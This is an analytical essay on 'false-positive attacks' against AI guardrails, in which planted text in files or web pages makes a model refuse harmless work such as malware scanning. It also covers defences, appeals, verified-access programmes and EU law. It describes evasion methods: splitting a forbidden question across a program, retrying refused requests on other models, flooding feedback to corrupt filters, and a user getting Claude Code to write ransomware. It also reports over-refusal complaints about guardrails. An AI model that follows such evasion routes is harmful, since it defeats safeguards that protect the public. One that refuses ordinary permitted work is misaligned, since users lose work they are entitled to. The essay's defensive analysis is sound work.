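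One recommended safeguard could make false-positive attacks easier. Anthropic suggests using a small model to screen tool results for planted instructions. Under its sample prompt, the screening model considers only whether such instructions are present, not whether they would work. An instruction that the main model would ignore could therefore block the document, which is the problem *BASIS* addresses. If the screen finds any planted instructions, Anthropic advises returning either an error or a summary that omits them. The summary works better against a false-positive attack because the user still gets the harmless content.

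The main argument against separation is that attackers can hide their own requests in files. Cunningham and colleagues describe users who scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a program, then asked the model to put them together and answer. The visible request looked like ordinary code analysis. A guardrail that ignored the file's contents as someone else's text would miss the question.

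Their experiments give some idea of how much judging parts in isolation can weaken a guardrail. Testers found 0.0187 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts in an older system that used one classifier for the input and another for the output alone. The rate was 0.0089 when a single classifier judged the output together with the input. This is only tentative evidence that a guardrail should know who supplied each part and still examine how the parts combine, because the two systems protected different models and the older one separated inputs from outputs, not users from files.

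### A second check after every refusal

An automated pipeline should record a refusal as "no verdict" and send the item to another check. The software has to look for refusals explicitly because, according to Anthropic's documentation, a refused request in a batch comes back marked "succeeded".

The second check can be another language model, a set of fixed rules, a sandbox or a person. Another model is the easiest to add. Anthropic can automatically retry a refused request on the model it recommends for that type of refusal, or on up to three models that the developer names. The user has to wait for the first attempt to fail, and Anthropic doesn't recommend a model for some types of refusal.

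An attacker might also exhaust the replacement model's usage limit. Anthropic warns that if the replacement has reached this limit, the application gets the original refusal. A flood of files with forbidden text could therefore make retries fail for other files, which resembles the overload attacks on guardrails.

Two models from the same company may also block the same file. Claude's guardrail blocked Cohen's sample in every setting he tried, although Loukides's news digest worked on a smaller Claude model. Fixed rules and sandboxes don't fail for the same reasons as a language model, so they make a better second check on software. Legal documents and news articles may have no such tool, so the second check would have to be another company's model or a person.

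Second checks work with today's guardrails and don't depend on the AI provider. They are the most dependable measure available to scanner operators.

### One suspect file through both measures

Take a package like the one Cohen tested. It claims to contain only type definitions, which should have nothing to run. Its main file starts with text imitating classified weapons documents, followed by disguised code that runs during installation. With both measures in place, a scanner could handle it like this:

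1. The scanner saves the file, holds the package back from users and encodes the file as a tool result labelled "unknown package, under analysis". The request asks whether the file is malicious and why.
2. The guardrail judges the request. Anthropic lists malware reverse engineering as a benign use that Fable 5's cybersecurity filter is not intended to block, so the request should pass.
3. The guardrail finds the weapons text and records it as part of the file. It doesn't treat the text as something the user has asked for.
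4. The model reports the planted text and the disguised code. The guardrail checks this report, finds no help with weapons in it and lets it through.
5. If the guardrail refuses anyway, the scanner records "no verdict" and keeps holding the package. Fixed rules look for code that runs on installation, and a sandbox shows whether the program tries to steal passwords.
6. If those checks disagree, a person decides. The scanner adds the planted text to the evidence, since an ordinary package has little reason to address an AI analyst.

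Steps 2 to 4 describe how a guardrail could work, but no provider has shown that its guardrail handles such a file reliably. The scanner operator controls steps 1, 5 and 6.

Suppose the file contains real instructions for making a weapon, and the user who submitted it wants the model to explain them. The request still looks like malware analysis. Separation has removed the immediate block, so the check on the answer has to catch any passage that repeats, corrects or completes the instructions. If it misses one, the user gets help that the original guardrail would have prevented.

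The scanner can reduce this risk by limiting the model's answer to a few fields, such as a verdict of "malicious" or "not malicious" and a reason chosen from a fixed list. The model can't pass on much of a recipe that way. But the analyst loses the detailed explanation that makes a language model useful, and would need a better-protected system to get it.

The second check has a different cost when the first refusal was correct. Retrying the same request gives a malicious user another chance. If each model wrongly answers a dangerous request 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, trying one model and three replacements raises the chance of an answer to

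1 − 0.99<sup>4</sup> = 3.9%.

Anthropic reduces the possible harm in some areas by using a less capable replacement. A scanner can avoid most of the problem by narrowing what the second check has to establish. A sandbox only has to show what the program does, without explaining the weapons text.

A person who reviews the file may have to read dangerous material, and the package stays on hold during the review. A day's delay does little harm if nobody urgently needs the package, but it could leave users exposed if the package is an urgent security fix. The operator therefore needs a faster route for important software.

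### Verdict on each defence

| Defence | Counterpart for language models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-file testing | Sets of harmless prompts | Carries over in part: finds broad errors, but no set is complete |
| Exact fingerprints | Exact matching of text | Carries over in part: works for test strings, not for meaning |
| Independent verdicts | Guard models of different kinds | Carries over in part: shared weights or data can cause shared mistakes |
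| A threshold of matches, a second matcher and human review | Several separate flags and a review before an account penalty | Carries over for accounts, but not for a decision on a single message |
| Testing new training data | Comparing refusals before and after training | Carries over in part: misses hidden triggers and narrow targets |
| Reputation of files and senders | Verified accounts | Carries over in part: an honest user may still supply a stranger's text |
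| Staged release and rollback | Silent trials, gradual release and withdrawal by the provider | Carries over for faulty updates, but gives little warning of an attack |
| Reversible quarantine | Removing a passage, switching models or restoring a saved session | Carries over, with some loss of time or quality |
| None: specific to language models | Judging the request separately from untrusted content | Promising but unproven, and can miss requests hidden in files |
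| None: specific to language models | A second check after every refusal | Works now, at the cost of delay, computing and sometimes staff time |

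## Which rules and remedies carry over to AI providers

When Claude Fable 5 wrongly blocks a request, the user usually gets an answer from a weaker model, but nobody has to decide whether the block was a mistake. Copyright law and the EU's Digital Services Act let people contest the removal of a page or the loss of an account, and both penalise some kinds of false complaint. Those rules are written for cases where somebody made an accusation, but when planted text sets off a guardrail, there may be no accuser to question or punish.

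### What a blocked user can do now

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 pass blocked biology and chemistry requests to Opus 5, and blocked requests about offensive cybersecurity to Opus 4.8. Users see a notice that the model has switched and a label showing which model wrote the answer. If they turn automatic switching off, a block pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model.

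Users can also complain. In June 2026, ClaudeDevs, Anthropic's account for developers, told users in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* to click thumbs-down on the replacement answer or run a feedback command in Claude Code, and pointed API customers to a "safeguard appeal form". Anthropic uses these reports to adjust its filters but doesn't promise to reply, so a successful complaint may help the next person with a similar question more than the person who sent it.

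When OpenAI blocks a cybersecurity request, users may see a message about temporarily limited access or be switched to another model, and API customers may get an error called "cyber_policy". OpenAI tells approved security professionals to contact Support if it blocks a clearly defensive request.

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) reproduces one of Anthropic's block notices. Helton received it after asking Claude Code about new settings for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when programmers do things such as save a change. In the notice, Anthropic named the subject that had caused the block and linked to its rules and an application for wider access. It also suggested editing the last message, starting a new session or switching models.

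That advice is useful to someone whose own wording caused the block. But if a web page caused it, editing the message might not help, and the notice didn't say which text had triggered the filter.

Some of Fable 5's safeguards were invisible at launch, including those on the development of advanced language models. After open-source researchers and AI safety experts objected, Anthropic made the safeguards visible. It told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Invisible safeguards would help a false-positive attacker, because the victim might never learn that a filter had been triggered.

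### Complaints from security researchers

Security researchers complained about Fable 5's guardrails when it launched. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force said the model rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post" (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*). A few weeks earlier, a writer at AppSec Santa (2026) had asked Claude Code how a worm that targets Claude Code steals access keys, and an earlier model's safeguards blocked the question.

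Dozens of experts signed an open letter that month against the US export controls that had taken Fable 5 offline. In the letter, they also called the guardrails notoriously oversensitive, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. After the model returned, one signatory, Luta Security founder Katie Moussouris, argued in her company's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations would never qualify for the less restricted version.

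Anthropic largely conceded the point. It said it had knowingly accepted false positives to release the model sooner, and it later narrowed the biology filter. The complaints don't show how often the guardrails were wrong, since many came from the first days after launch and people rarely post about requests that worked. None of these researchers blamed planted text, but a victim of planted text might have described the problem much the same way.

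### Wider access for verified users

All three companies give approved security professionals wider access. The table compares the basic level of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, the basic level of OpenAI's Daybreak, and the programme described in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

| | Anthropic: Defense Access | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Google: Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Individuals on eligible paid plans, and organisations | Organisations |
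| Check on the applicant | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie, plus registration details for an organisation | Identity check for individuals; organisations may have a separate process | Background check on security history and ethical record |
| Account security | Multi-factor login, and API keys replaced at least every seven days | A physical security key for individuals | Login that resists phishing, and records of employees' use |
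| After a rejection | The applicant can reapply after seven days | The applicant can retry if the system offers it; Support can't overturn the decision or explain the checks | Google describes no appeal |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. Decisions on its two higher levels, for organisations that test systems by attacking them, take longer. Google is the least open about how it chooses who gets access. It published no selection criteria when it announced a restricted cybersecurity model in July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

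Users can be denied access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported passing the identity check and still being refused. Anthropic had approved the same researcher instantly. OpenAI's Support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* describes a user who lost access when a paid plan lapsed and could not get it back, although OpenAI's email had said to contact Support about errors. These are individual accounts, but OpenAI has acknowledged a separate fault that led it to remove some users' access. It apologised and told them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval.

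Customers who reach a model through another company's product can get stuck between that company and the model's provider. In *Cyber blocks*, a developer of security software who used Claude through the coding tool Cursor said most prompts were being blocked. Anthropic told the developer to apply through Cursor, but Cursor replied that it was still working on this and would offer it to large customers first.

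Anthropic's approval normally covers only work on an organisation's own systems, so a company that sells a malware scanner needs to apply separately for that product. The approval also does not loosen the biology safeguards, which text like the Hades comment may trigger. Anthropic has a separate verification programme for biology, but it is meant for life scientists.

### Suspensions and appeals

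A suspension usually does more harm than a refusal, because the user loses the whole service. Anthropic lets banned users log in to reach an appeal form, delete their account or export their data, though the company may withhold some of the data. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has paused can request a review. The company warns that replies are taking longer than normal.

OpenAI emails users the reason for closing their account and a link to appeal, and has a form for people who can't find the email. It doesn't guarantee that an appeal will restore the account. *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25* (2026) describes an appeal that was still unanswered after several days. The post can't establish whether OpenAI was wrong to close the account.

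Anthropic publishes figures that give some idea of how often it reverses its decisions. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, compared with the 690,000 it reported for the same months of 2025.

| Period | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

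The success rate of appeals more than tripled in the latest period, perhaps because Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or banned different kinds of accounts. It bans people for opening an account from an unsupported country as well as for making dangerous requests, and the totals don't separate the two. They also don't show how many of the 42,000 users lost their accounts because of something a stranger wrote. Anthropic could find out by having reviewers record whether the offending text came from the user or from outside content.

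### Penalties without an accuser

The men who sent false notices against T-shirt shops had to make a claim to Google, and YouTube could trace Christopher Brady through the accounts he used. Someone who plants text in a web page makes no claim to the AI provider and needs no account with it. The page's owner may be easy to find, but on a wiki or a review site the owner may not have written the text. Section 512(f), the penalty for false copyright notices, also requires a false statement, and a planted paragraph asking for help with a weapon may contain no factual claim.

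The provider does know who the blocked user is. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on the amount of violating material across the customer's entire account. A stranger could therefore send forbidden requests to a shop that uses Claude to answer support tickets, and these could count towards a warning to the shop.

Penalties suit lies told in an application for wider access. Under OpenAI's terms, giving false information on the application form is a material breach. A penalty works here because the applicant is named, has made a statement and has something to lose. It would deter someone who wanted to misuse the model, but not someone who planted text to stop other people from using it.

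Before penalising a user, a provider could at least establish who supplied the text. The conversation record normally shows this, unless an application has pasted outside text into its prompt. Privacy settings can also remove the evidence. Anthropic requires members of its verification programme to let it keep their data, but exempts some organisations from this requirement. An exempt organisation should keep its own logs, because otherwise it may be unable to show that somebody else supplied the text.

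### Counter-notices

Under American copyright law, a removed page is restored 10 to 14 business days after a counter-notice unless the sender of the original takedown notice sues. That is far too slow for appealing an AI model's refusal, because a programmer who needs an answer this afternoon will reword the question or use another model instead of waiting two weeks.

The timetable is more reasonable for a suspension, but automatic restoration is not. Anthropic upheld about 356,000 of the 398,000 bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026. Restoring every appealed account after two weeks would have reversed all of those bans, only some of which were presumably mistaken. Automatic restoration is workable under the copyright rule because a genuine owner can go to court to stop it. When someone has asked for help with a weapon, there may be nobody who could do that.

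A deadline for the provider's decision would fit better. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in that period. If each took ten minutes, reviewing them would require about 46 people working eight hours every day, which a company of its size could afford, though difficult cases would take longer. While users waited, the provider could restore ordinary use to those with a plausible explanation and keep the riskiest subjects blocked.

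### Trusted flaggers and verified users

A national regulator approves trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act, whereas AI companies choose their own verified users. The two groups can also cause opposite errors. A dishonest flagger can get harmless material removed, which is a false positive, while a dishonest verified user can get dangerous help that the guardrail would otherwise have blocked, which is a false negative.

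Helton's experience illustrates the second risk. Anthropic approved Helton's application within days in April 2026 and warned that it would still not allow ransomware, but Helton then got Claude Code to write some. Helton compared the programme to banks' mandatory customer identity checks and thought the vetting was not very robust. Anthropic has since divided the programme into three levels with different requirements, so this one test is weak evidence about the current version.

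Criminals can also steal a verified account. Anthropic requires API keys to expire within seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will not allow API keys and will require a login method that a fake website can't capture. OpenAI's physical security keys also protect logins from fake websites. OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the security settings to restore routine access, so an impostor can't persuade them to hand over an account. But an owner who loses every physical key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

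A false-positive attacker would want a stolen verified account in order to ruin its owner's standing. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules. A thief who made forbidden requests could therefore leave a security team without its tools during an attack. A provider could limit the damage by freezing only the stolen key instead of the whole organisation's access, and by agreeing in advance on a person to call.

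### What companies share about attacks on guardrails

After the 2013 attack on its antivirus software, Microsoft asked companies that shared samples to attest to the samples' origin, and helped set up a cross-vendor working group. Batchelder and Jia also wanted vendors to control which files they passed on, because sharing a crafted file made it look more important than it was.

AI companies have begun to cooperate on jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks. Anthropic has not announced similar plans for attacks that make a guardrail block harmless requests.

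The draft scale would give such attacks the lowest rating. The first of its four measures is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. A finding that scores zero on this measure is rated "informational" and isn't scored further. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw discovered in 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone else would have scored high, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. An induced refusal produces no dangerous answer, so it would presumably score zero too, even if it stopped a malware scanner used by thousands of companies.

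A separate scale for induced refusals could measure how many people the trigger can reach, how long the block lasts, and whether anything dangerous gets through as a result. Claude's old refusal string would have rated fairly high on duration.

Anthropic's reporting programme on HackerOne, a platform for disclosing security flaws, has the same gap. Anthropic invites researchers to submit potential cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5, but the invitation doesn't mention induced refusals. A researcher who found a way to induce refusals could report it through the ordinary feedback button, where it would be mixed in with complaints about single blocked questions. It is unclear whether OpenAI's or Google's bounty programmes would accept such a report. Providers may also see the problem as someone else's to fix, as Kaspersky did when researchers made its antivirus product delete databases.

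Focusing on jailbreaks can cause wrong blocks. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported that they got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government learned of the report and imposed export controls, and Anthropic shut the model off for everyone for almost three weeks. Anthropic's tests then showed that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Moussouris, who had read the research, said the behaviour was "not a guardrail bypass" but ordinary defensive work. Anthropic still trained a filter to block the behaviour, and the filter produced more false positives in routine coding.

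Nothing suggests that Amazon wanted this result. But a competitor or a prankster could learn from the episode that exaggerating a minor jailbreak in a report may get a useful function blocked. The severity scale should help, because it would give a company and a government grounds to agree that a finding was minor.

If AI companies started exchanging examples of harmful text to train their guard models, one company's "dangerous" label on a harmless paragraph could spread to the others, as Kaspersky's fake detections did in 2010. Microsoft's attestation rule would be useful here, and each example would need a record of its source and of who had checked it. A cross-company group could also warn operators about new trigger text in malware, but the warnings would have to be private at first because publishing the text helps imitators.

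### Legal duties in late 2026

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the first such designation for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" because it can search the web to answer a question. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of the search function in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million, according to *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, a note by the law firm Burges Salmon.

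OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. It must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, including risks to fundamental rights. It must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The Act requires the risk assessment to consider deliberate manipulation of the service. Planting pages that stop ChatGPT from answering questions about a company or a politician could reasonably count as such manipulation.

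The designation probably doesn't give a user the right to appeal a refusal. The Act's statements of reasons and internal appeals are meant for services that host or publish users' material, and a refusal withholds the model's answer rather than removing something the user posted. A suspension is closer to what these rules cover, but they would apply only if the chatbot, or the feature involved, counts as hosting.

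Anthropic says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the EU's Digital Services Act, but the overview of its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) doesn't list them. The report describes the model's training and prompt classifiers separately from the content moderation that the Act covers, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't count an ordinary refusal as moderation. Anthropic also says that the EU's reporting templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai.

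The EU AI Act applies to the models themselves. Burges Salmon lists duties on risk management, transparency and technical documentation, which vary with how the law classifies a model, and warns that they don't correspond neatly to the Digital Services Act. None of these duties gives users a right to have a refusal explained or reversed. As of December 2026, EU users whose requests are wrongly refused therefore depend mostly on the provider's own policies. Regulators, however, may soon be able to ask OpenAI how it manages wrongful refusals overall.

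### Would better explanations help dangerous users?

Detailed reasons and easy appeals could help people who want dangerous assistance. When Anthropic revealed its hidden safeguards, it said that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so it would have to accept more false positives to keep them effective. Moussouris, who wants weaker guardrails, agreed that a refusal probably leaks information about what a filter detects. If explanations help attackers and the provider responds by widening the filter, honest users could be blocked more often, even though the notices they get are clearer.

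Whether a provider should explain a refusal depends on what the explanation contains. A provider can name the source of the offending text, such as "the second web page", without revealing the words or the filter's score. Someone who typed the whole request learns nothing new from this, but the victim of a planted page learns what to remove. An attacker could split a request across many files to see which one the notice names, but they can already find that file by testing half the files at a time. With the notice, they would need a few less attempts and would trigger fewer of the repeated refusals that might expose them.

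Appeals against suspensions reveal less than appeals against blocked answers, because a person who wins one only gets back an account with the same guardrails. If reviewers had wrongly restored 1% of the accounts whose bans were justified, about 3,600 people would have regained access to Claude in the first half of 2026, compared with the 42,000 whose bans Anthropic overturned. This would still be a bad tradeoff if even a few of the 3,600 were capable of serious harm, so reviewers need to see what each person was accused of.

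Complaints about individual refusals carry another risk, because Anthropic uses them to adjust its filters. Spammers voted "not spam" on their own messages to corrupt mail filters, and people who want weapons advice could likewise send thousands of complaints about correct blocks. Limiting each account's influence and having specialists check complaints would make this harder, but would also slow the correction of real mistakes.

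The case for secrecy is strongest when a provider checks identities. If OpenAI explained exactly why a document had failed, forgers could use the explanation to improve the next one. But this doesn't justify refusing to review a rejection, because a trained reviewer could re-examine the researcher's application and approve or reject it without disclosing how the checks work.
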